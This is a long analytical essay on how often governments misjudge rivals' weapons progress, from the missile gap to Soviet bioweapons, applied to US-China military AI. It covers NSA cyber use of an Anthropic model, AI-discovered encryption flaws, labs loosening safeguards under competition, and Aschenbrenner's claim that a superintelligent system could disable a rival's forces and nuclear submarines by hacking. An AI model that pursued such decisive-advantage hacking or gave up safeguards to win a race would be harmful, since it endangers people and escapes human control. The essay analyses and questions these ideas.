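Each of these cases is in the history books because someone was surprised, so looking only at them makes intelligence agencies seem to be surprised more often than they are. To know how often states underestimate their rivals, one would also have to count the times when they were right.

Correct forecasts attract much less attention than mistaken ones. At least ten days before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, American analysts warned that it was prepared to do so, although they couldn't say exactly when or with how many troops. They also predicted well in advance when the Soviets would field land-based missiles with several warheads each. Both successes come from the CIA's reviews of its own work, published in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

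One of those reviews, from 1989, comes close to giving an error rate for adoption. It covered all 17 of the intercontinental weapon systems that analysts had predicted the Soviet Union would bring into service from 1970 on. Six arrived about when the analysts expected, ten arrived late and one arrived early. In every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986, analysts also overestimated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 they expected more than 90 percent of Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers to be new by 1985, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 percent. The reasons included technical trouble and arms control treaty limits.

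One early arrival in 17 is about 6 percent. In the insurance example, preparing for a fast rival was worth the money if the chance of one was above 8 percent. A rate of 6 percent would favour the calming argument, but 17 systems are too few to show that the true rate is below 8 percent. Even if the systems were independent of each other, it could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 29 percent. The list also leaves out any weapons that analysts failed to predict, and it covers missiles, submarines and bombers, which take a decade or more to develop.

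Researchers who have counted estimates of nuclear programmes disagree about whether the estimates are usually too high or too low. One of them reports in Good Authority that since the 1960s the United States has underestimated countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as it has overestimated it. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo sees a decades-old pattern of exaggeration. The abstract of *Misunderestimation* (2006) reports that some programmes were overestimated and others underestimated. The researchers may partly be answering different questions. An agency can overestimate how many countries want the bomb and also underestimate how far those building it have got.

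Estimates are hard to score even when the records are complete. In CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, officials who reviewed their 1967 estimates five years later admitted that their scores were unavoidably subjective. They also left out minor judgements and those that were hard to check. When a forecast gives a probability, one outcome cannot show whether it was right. If an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that the PLA will field a system by 2030, and it does, the analyst may have been wrong or may have been right about an unlikely event. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes the standard solution, which is to check whether, across many judgements, events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. No public record of this kind exists for forecasts of military AI.

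A rival can also change its plans in response to one's own. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the CIA's Soviet estimates, complains in the agency's *Watching the Bear* that his colleagues almost never considered this. If an American build-up persuaded Soviet leaders to order more missiles, a forecast that was reasonable at the time could later look like an underestimate.

Intelligence agencies tend to overcorrect for past errors. Wohlstetter traced the missile gap to an earlier underestimate of how soon the Soviets would first test an intercontinental missile. Embarrassment over the missile gap then encouraged the low forecasts of the 1960s. After the Soviet build-up proved those wrong, analysts based their forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s on its pace, but the Soviets never built that fast again. In Iraq's case, a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts who had missed so much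 before 1991 were determined not to repeat the mistake, and this helped to persuade them in 2002 that Iraq had restarted a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

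## What happened when the rival really was slow?

Iraq was no longer developing weapons of mass destruction in 2002, but the United States invaded the next year, partly because it believed Iraq still was. In several other well-documented cases, governments armed against a rival that was slow, stalled or had given up, because they didn't know this, didn't believe it, or had other reasons to continue. The best example in favor of waiting is the nineteenth-century British navy, which deliberately let others try new kinds of warship first.

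### The German atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project grew out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, dates the peak of that fear to mid-1942, when the Americans moved from research to production. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as the Americans. His warning also supported his request to speed up the American project.

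He was right about what they knew. But at about the same time, the Germans decided not to make a bomb a priority. They thought it would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued small-scale reactor research. Meanwhile, according to the Nuclear Museum, American officials assumed, unless they had firm evidence otherwise, that the best German scientists had all of German industry behind them.

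The German decision followed the calming argument. Officials expected their rivals to get nowhere, so they saw no need to hurry, and they were badly wrong. Germany surrendered two months before the first American test, which is the only reason the mistake didn't decide the war in Europe.

The Allies learned of Germany's slowness gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, it could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and it saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while there were reports that Germany had enough raw material. In November, eight months before the first American test, an American scientific mission called Alsos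 captured German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves does not seem to have been entirely convinced until Allied troops had seized the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945.

By then the project had another purpose. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis would change if they meant to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building the bomb as a deterrent to building it for a first strike on a country that had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear there was no race with Germany.

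The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. In 1942 the spending was a reasonable precaution, since nobody could rule out a German bomb and the damage would have been enormous. By late 1944 the German danger could no longer justify the project, but the factories were nearly finished and the war with Japan was still going on. The project also gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry its own bomb.

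Houghton points out that American intelligence got the German programme right but then misjudged the Soviet one by almost four years. One difference is that the Alsos mission followed an invading army into German laboratories, questioned the scientists and read their files. No government can check a rival's progress that way in peacetime.

### The bomber gap

At Moscow's Aviation Day in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same ten heavy bombers over the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012). Observers who thought they had seen 60 aircraft drew alarming conclusions about Soviet production. In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to be president, held three months of hearings, which concluded that the Soviet Union already had more large jet bombers than the United States.

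American intelligence agencies forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it had converted to refuel other aircraft, according to Raymond Garthoff's history for the CIA. In 1954 the agencies also expected the Soviet air force to have 850 tankers by 1959, although it had no experience of refuelling in the air. It eventually acquired about 70.

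The United States bought more bombers in the meantime. In 1955 the Air Force sped up the production schedule for its new B-52 by 35 percent, to have 500 by 1958 instead of 1959, Time reported. By June 1956 the planned peak rate was 20 a month, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press (1956). That summer the Senate voted nearly $1 billion more for the Air Force than the Eisenhower administration wanted, according to an editorial in the archive Papers Past.

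But this case also gives the calming argument some support, because reliable evidence that the rival was slow reduced what the United States bought. In July 1956 the new U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found none of the bombers that had caused most of the alarm. Those pictures allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for still more B-52s. It could not tell the public why without revealing the flights, so the debate continued in Congress for another year or two.

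### The missile gap

Americans then began to worry about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Until early 1957 American estimators expected the first ones to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In December the estimators said there could be 100 Soviet ICBMs in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

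American analysts had very little evidence, and they filled the gaps with assumptions about what the Soviet Union was able to do. Some predicted that it would build 500 missiles a year, which The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces to extrapolations from American economic capacity. The published figures also described how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, but readers took them as forecasts of how many they would deploy. The Pentagon didn't begin to tell Congress what was probable until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By then the CIA had cut its figure for the end of that year from 100 missiles to 36, but the Soviets finished the year with two.

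US intelligence agencies drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The Soviets largely stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy took the pause to mean that the missile had problems, while Air Force intelligence thought that the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large estimate of the Soviet force, since it would operate most of the missiles the United States bought in response.

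Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. A state with few missiles has good reason to hide the shortage, because a rival that knows about it may press harder.

American officials also had reason to fear underestimating the Soviet Union. A 1960 estimate, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, described a possible Soviet programme that by about mid-1961 could severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo. Time magazine's *What About the Missile Gap?* argued that the gap might be larger than officials admitted, since Americans had underestimated Soviet technology before. It called for the government to push ahead as fast as it could with two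 new missiles, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, saying that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled that it took him three or four weeks in office to discover that the gap was in America's favour. The intelligence agencies took longer, and in early September 1961 their estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers still ranged from "a few" to 125. Later that month, after much better coverage of likely Soviet missile sites, they settled on 10 to 25, in an estimate published as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

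They also worked out why the Soviets had so few ICBM launchers. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build only a handful and wait for a better one. Under the calming argument, a sensible government would do the same. Air Force intelligence dissented and insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Soviets had moved faster on medium-range missiles, with 250 to 300 launchers by the same estimate, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

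McNamara kept the missiles that the missile gap had helped to justify. His early 1961 budget review, published by the Office of the Historian, added $2 billion, or about 5 percent, to the next year's defence budget. Over half was for nuclear forces and air defence. The review sped up Polaris and paid for factories that could double Minuteman production if necessary. McNamara called this an "insurance philosophy". He had a reason that didn't depend on the missile gap. American bombers sat on about 60 poorly protected bases, so even a fairly small Soviet force could threaten them in a surprise attack, while missiles in submarines and underground silos would survive.

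That explains why he wanted Minuteman and Polaris, but not why he wanted so many. By 1964 the United States had more than 800 ICBMs and the Soviet Union about 200. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*. McNamara said in the speech that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case", but admitted that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. President Johnson said that year that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be far off, and that "we were building things we didn't need to build", as quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Missile gap*.

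The cost is hard to isolate. Defence budgets for the four years from 1962 totalled about $30 billion more than they would have at the 1961 level, but much of this went to conventional forces. Some of the extra missiles looked less wasteful by the end of the decade, after a Soviet build-up that American forecasters had failed to predict, but the American build-up may have helped to cause the Soviet one. In October 1961 American officials publicly announced how far ahead they were, and a year later Khrushchev tried to put some of his plentiful medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Historians disagree about his motives, but one was probably to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

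Not every overestimate set off a race. In the mid-1950s American agencies also greatly overestimated Soviet submarines and all-weather fighters, and expected the Soviet Union to build aircraft carriers. Garthoff thinks that none of these errors had an important influence on national policy. The bomber and missile gaps were probably different because those weapons could destroy American cities and forces in a single attack, whereas submarines and carriers would at worst have made a war at sea harder.

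### Biological weapons after 1969

Biological weapons are a more extreme case than the missile gap, because one side stopped its offensive programme instead of just being slow. President Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972. But the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities and could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start.

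Soviet officials partly doubted that the Americans had stopped. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls this distrust an important factor. Journalists watched the Americans destroy their weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes, but he complained that the visit was superficial. In mandatory briefings, the KGB, the security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on offensive weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to the Soviet version, the United States had closed its government laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

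Vaccine and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment, so a tour of the old buildings could not have disproved that story. The treaty didn't help, because its negotiators had dropped a British proposal for inspections. Similarly, a government that publicly closed a military AI programme could continue it at a company, and its rival would find this very hard to detect.

The United States may have made matters worse by deceiving the Soviet Union. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the offensive programme was secretly continuing, apparently without telling the rest of the government, and they stopped only in mid-1971. Researchers disagree about how much this mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012)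 describes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which suggests that the false stories may have fuelled the Soviet effort. According to the history, Soviet officials seem to have made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. But after interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since raising anthrax production is a smaller decision than building a new programme.

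The Soviet Union also had strong internal reasons for its biological weapons programme. In the late 1960s the programme was making so little progress that commanders considered closing it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the leadership, wanted money to catch up in the new field of genetic engineering, and he reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten medicines but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, needed a reason to keep it, and an American threat helped both men make their case. The Soviet weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. This also suggests that the programme was more than a reply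 to an American one.

Soviet leaders' doubt that the United States had stopped was therefore probably not the main cause, but it helped Smirnov and Ovchinnikov argue that national defence required a new programme.

The American halt calmed the West but not the Soviet Union. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, says that Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved experts to other work because they assumed biological weapons no longer mattered. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, yet a senior British official described the threat that year as nebulous. The West learned how large the Soviet programme was only after the director of one of the programme's laboratories defected in October 1989.

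### American precision weapons

By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union could match American nuclear weapons and was adding thousands of tanks along the border between the two German states, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019). The Pentagon hoped to make up for its smaller numbers with accuracy. In 1978 it began a research programme called Assault Breaker, in which an aircraft's radar would find tank columns far behind the front and guide a missile towards them. The missile would then release many small bombs, each designed to home in on a tank.

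Soviet military theorists took this more seriously than most American officers did. In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Dima Adamsky describes how they concluded that sensors, computers and accurate conventional weapons would together cause a "military-technical revolution". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff until 1984, warned that such weapons were becoming nearly as effective as small nuclear ones. The Americans had the technology but no comparable theory. Pentagon analysts took up the idea later, partly from reading Soviet work, and wrote their own major assessment in the early 1990s.

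The US military was slow to adopt these weapons. It never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system, though the radar aircraft and the missile that grew out of it were both used in the 1991 Gulf War. Even in that war, which made precision bombing famous, fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used were guided. By then, Soviet planners had been worrying about these weapons for over a decade. They had seen prototypes, budgets and articles in American journals, and they wrongly believed that the Pentagon had a coherent plan.

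The Soviet fear was premature but reasonable. Ogarkov was right about where warfare was going, and American slowness gave his country years to prepare. But the Soviet Union couldn't use that time, because its industry was weak in the electronics these weapons needed. Ogarkov lost his post in 1984 after pressing for more investment in advanced technology. A rival's slowness does little to reassure a state that expects to be even slower. How much the Soviet Union spent because of this particular fear is unclear.

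### The Admiralty lets others go first

In the mid-nineteenth century Britain had by far the largest navy, so it had the most to lose from any new kind of warship that made existing ones obsolete. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, preferred not to introduce such ships itself. If another country did, British yards could copy the idea, improve on it and build more of the ships. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the navy's ship designs, set out this policy in a memorandum in June 1858. He wrote it because he thought it was time to stop waiting for other countries to go first.

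In March of that year France had begun building *Gloire*, the first seagoing ironclad, a wooden steamship covered in iron plates. The Admiralty knew about it within months, since nobody could hide a warship that took more than two years to build. But it spent almost a year arguing over how to respond, and ordered HMS *Warrior* only in May 1859. *Gloire* entered service in August 1860, and *Warrior* was complete in October 1861.

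| | *Gloire* | HMS *Warrior* |
|---|---|---|
| Begun | March 1858 | May 1859 |
| Ready | August 1860 | October 1861 |
| Building time | 29 months | 29 months |
| Displacement | About 5,600 tons | About 9,100 tons |
| Hull | Wood | Iron |

Britain's *Warrior* and France's *Gloire* took equally long to build, so Britain finished 14 months later only because it started 14 months later. In the same building time, British yards produced a ship that was much larger and faster than *Gloire* and made of iron throughout. French industry could not yet supply iron hulls for most of France's new ships. France also had no second seagoing ironclad ready until 1862, and one ship could not defeat the British fleet, so Britain could tolerate the 14-month delay.

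The Admiralty kept changing *Warrior*'s design, and the ship's builders needed £50,000 of extra public money to stay in business. The French ships also contributed to an invasion scare in Britain. In 1860 a royal commission recommended spending nearly £12 million on forts around the dockyards, compared with the roughly £377,000 that *Warrior* cost. The forts that Britain built cost the public far more than the navy's delay had, and they never had to fight off a French invasion.

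The Admiralty later stopped waiting for rivals to go first. In October 1905 it began building HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with so many large guns that it made Britain's own fleet look out of date. It did so partly because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships. Letting them go first would have saved little and might have lost Britain its lead.

### What made waiting possible

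Britain could safely wait for France, although France was not an especially slow rival. The Soviet Union was extremely slow at building ICBMs in 1961, but the United States would not wait. The rival's speed therefore doesn't explain the difference on its own. Waiting is safe when the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time the rival needs to do serious harm. To choose to wait, a government also has to believe this at the time.

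| Case | What the rival was doing | Could the other side check? | Could it respond in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Small-scale reactor research | Fully only after an invasion | Not if Germany finished first |
| Soviet bombers | Building about 150 | Yes, from July 1956 | Yes, it was already ahead |
| Soviet ICBMs | Deploying four by 1961 | Not until 1961 | Officials feared not |
| American biological weapons | Had ended the programme | No | Doubtful, Soviet biology was far behind |
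| American precision weapons | Testing many, fielding few | Partly, from public sources | No, its electronics were too weak |
| French ironclads | Building its first few | Yes, in the shipyards | Yes |

In the two rows where both answers are yes, the government showed restraint. Britain held off until France moved, and Eisenhower refused the additional bombers. Where either answer is no, the government usually prepared for a faster rival than the one it faced, although the Soviet biological programme also had other causes. Six cases can't prove a rule, and like the famous underestimates, they are not a random sample.

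The Pentagon can respond quickly with AI software, as it did by adding Claude to Maven, but it can't easily see which AI programs PLA headquarters rely on. A large Chinese drone build-up would probably be visible, but the United States can't quickly match it while important parts have no American supplier. Building a supply chain for those parts could do more to let the United States wait safely than another estimate of how slow the PLA is.

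### A new missile gap?

Jack Shanahan, who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre and led Maven in its early years, has warned that Americans could repeat the missile-gap error over Chinese AI. Yet he also testified to a Senate forum that AI could rival the agricultural and industrial revolutions (Shanahan, 2023). He was still challenging the idea of an "AI arms race" in July 2025 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (CNAS, 2025), and he has discussed the unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese (CNAS, *Jack Shanahan*, 2026).

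Official language has since become more urgent. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said that it aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. The following month the Pentagon requested its huge increase in autonomy funding. The 2030 date is a Chinese goal, and reading it as a forecast would repeat the mistake of reading "could deploy 500 missiles" as "will".

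Americans recently underestimated China's progress in AI models, as DeepSeek showed, but they could still be exaggerating how much PLA units routinely use AI. Photographs of Soviet launch sites ended the belief in a missile gap within about four years of Sputnik. A mistaken belief that China leads in military adoption could last much longer, because the use of AI is much harder to photograph.

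## Does the race depend on military adoption at all?

Part of the rivalry does not depend on how many PLA units use AI. A small team can use it to break into a foreign network without the rest of the military adopting it. Companies build frontier models mainly to sell them. And some people expect AI so powerful that a lead of a year or two would be decisive, even if the leader's bureaucracy were slow to use it. If these contests matter more than the one over drones and targeting software, the argument that slow adoption calms the rivalry does not address its most important part.

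### Hackers and codebreakers

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Pentagon, which moved to cut off Anthropic's products in February 2026. About two months later, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using it by 19 April, despite the Pentagon's move. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access because it thought the model was too good at hacking for a wider release. Most of them were using it to look for flaws in their own systems, but Axios couldn't establish how the NSA was using it.

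In June, Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) described a claim that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for attacks and had about six of the company's engineers working inside the agency. Mythos had also reportedly broken into the NSA's own classified systems within hours, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026). The fullest account is a New York Times report from August, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials let the NSA use Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the US military's defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping would have been "unilateral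 disarmament".

Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and experimental use isn't military adoption, which means routine use at scale. But a hacking team that gets into the network controlling a power grid poses much the same threat even if most of the Pentagon still uses AI for paperwork.

Horowitz's theory would predict quick adoption here. The NSA's staff already break into computers for a living, so a model that finds flaws faster doesn't change their main job or threaten their standing. The agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up tasks that take analysts days or weeks, making them "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in cyberspace, is building systems that can swap one company's model for another's. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the systems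 should work even if operators wanted to use a Chinese open-source model (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected something like this in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). Cowen thought the US government, parts of which still run software from the 1960s, would be among the last places to use strong AI. Clark suspected that it might change quickly, starting with national security. Cowen agreed that "that will happen quickly", but he had doubts about the rest of government, such as the education and housing departments. Neither gave much of a reason, and Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract four months later. They were right about the NSA and about targeting in Iran, but so far not about autonomous weapons.

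Politics and staffing can still hinder adoption. In June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By August the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, said it probably needed the AI-focused reorganisation that its leaders were reportedly planning, but that success would depend on execution and on a workforce with many people close to retirement (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

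Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was arguably the most successful attack of its kind and "really hard to achieve". He contrasted it with the magic cyber weapons people tend to imagine, which open any network instantly. Models have become much better at finding flaws since then, but a team still has to get in unnoticed, stay in, and do something useful at the right moment.

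China has such teams too. During the Biden administration, before anyone had a model like Mythos, Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Better models would let the same people do more. How soon they could do so depends little on how long PLA commanders take to trust decision-support software.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

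On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained the warning in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Each company said that its tests of models it hadn't released had turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, and that neither had worked with the other. Because the flaws are mathematical, they have always existed, and they don't affect the government's post-quantum standards.

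Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the government first, named no algorithms and will not publish their methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public but recommended a faster switch, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

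The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) quotes an NSA notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. But on the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the danger is to a few valuable secrets that a capable foreign government might go after, rather than to everyone's bank account.

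The NSA didn't wait for evidence that a rival had found the weaknesses too. Waiting would have been unwise, because a government that can read another's messages keeps that secret. The companies gave a reason for haste when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two companies succeeded separately within months, even if they didn't find exactly the same things, so a third with a comparable model might well succeed too. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are perhaps three to seven months behind the best American ones. The gap may be wider for finding weaknesses like these, because the American companies used models they hadn't released.

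Even someone who expects the PLA to be slow should probably accept this worst-case planning. To exploit a weakness of this kind, a foreign intelligence service would need a capable model, some mathematicians and computers, while the defender has to replace the vulnerable cryptography everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to be several years away and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The Pentagon will probably take longer, because they are young software companies and it has much older systems, including aircraft designed in the 1950s.

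Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs one year to find a weakness and the Pentagon needs four years to replace the affected systems. Some of the Pentagon's messages would then be exposed for three years. If it replaced the systems in two years, the exposure would last one year. A rival can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, once it knows how. The Pentagon's own slowness causes most of the harm, however slowly the PLA's ordinary units adopt AI.

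Codebreaking still depends on adoption at a later stage. Someone has to translate the messages, work out what they mean and get them to a commander who will act on them. But intelligence agencies have done this for decades, and they can put a new source through the same channels.

### Why companies race

Companies would compete to build the best model even if no army wanted it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, describes this competition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House. In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each warned that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage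 attributes some of this change to better testing procedures and the rest to competition, mostly with other companies.

Governments shape this race, particularly through export controls on chips, but not consistently. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China one of the last AI chips it could still sell there. In July, after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration let the sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called the policy "incoherent" in a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A government that cared only about the military balance would be unlikely to let its main rival buy better chips, unless it thought controls would merely push Chinese companies towards the black market or their own designs.

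The military rivalry also affects commercial AI companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to The Cipher Brief. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complains that a few private firms have an effective veto over how the United States can use AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that complaint understandable, but it also showed that the department could turn to other suppliers.

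The model race matters more to the military balance as armed forces get better at installing new models. A six-month lead in models is worth very little to a military that takes years to install each one, but considerably more to one that takes days. In August, an anonymous Pentagon official defending the department's record said it had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. ChatGPT took 203 days to reach the Pentagon's platform after OpenAI announced the plan. However, integrating a model is much easier than learning to fight with it.

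### "What about China?"

American officials and company leaders often mention China when someone proposes slowing AI development. In May 2026, Trump dropped a draft order that would have made companies submit models for a government safety review, partly because advisers told him a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors. By August, more than 1,300 AI workers had called for slower development. Some people, including members of the administration, answered "What about China?" because they feared the United States would lose its lead of roughly six months.

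Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that month about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Both statements appear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

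None of these arguments includes how long either military would need to start using a better model. That is a serious problem for the calming argument, because officials can't take comfort from slow adoption if they aren't thinking about adoption. They might be persuaded to think about it, but they would still have economic reasons to race. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarised the case that people in Washington made for beating China to superhuman AI, which was that a decisive Chinese advantage would end America's economic and military dominance. Evidence that the PLA is slow to adopt AI is relevant only to the military part of that case.

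Some of this talk may also be insincere, or at least convenient. Rendall and his co-authors cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that US-associated actors had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation. Rendall and his colleagues find that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it is trying to get there first. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They warn, though, that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep telling it that a race has begun, in which case talk about models would have started the spiral before any military had bought anything.

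### Aschenbrenner's decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could be decisive. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would do research so quickly that a century of military progress might take less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be worth decades of ordinary progress.

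He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis and destroying more than 3,000 tanks.

He also argues that if AI systems improved themselves fast enough, in what he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of months could be decisive. The first superintelligent systems might be enough to defeat a rival even "before being broadly deployed", because they could shut down its forces by hacking. He thinks the leader could probably also destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they were used, for example by finding its submarines. He concludes that the United States has to stay well ahead, partly so that it has time to pause for safety. It could spend six months making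 its AI safe if it had a lead of two years, but not if it led by only two months.

This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. If AI makes military technology advance ten times faster, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 ordinary years, about the gap in technology in the Gulf War. A lead of three to seven months equals only about two and a half to six years, a gap that militaries routinely face. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires either a much bigger lead than current estimates for AI models, or an intelligence explosion that makes progress much more than ten times faster.

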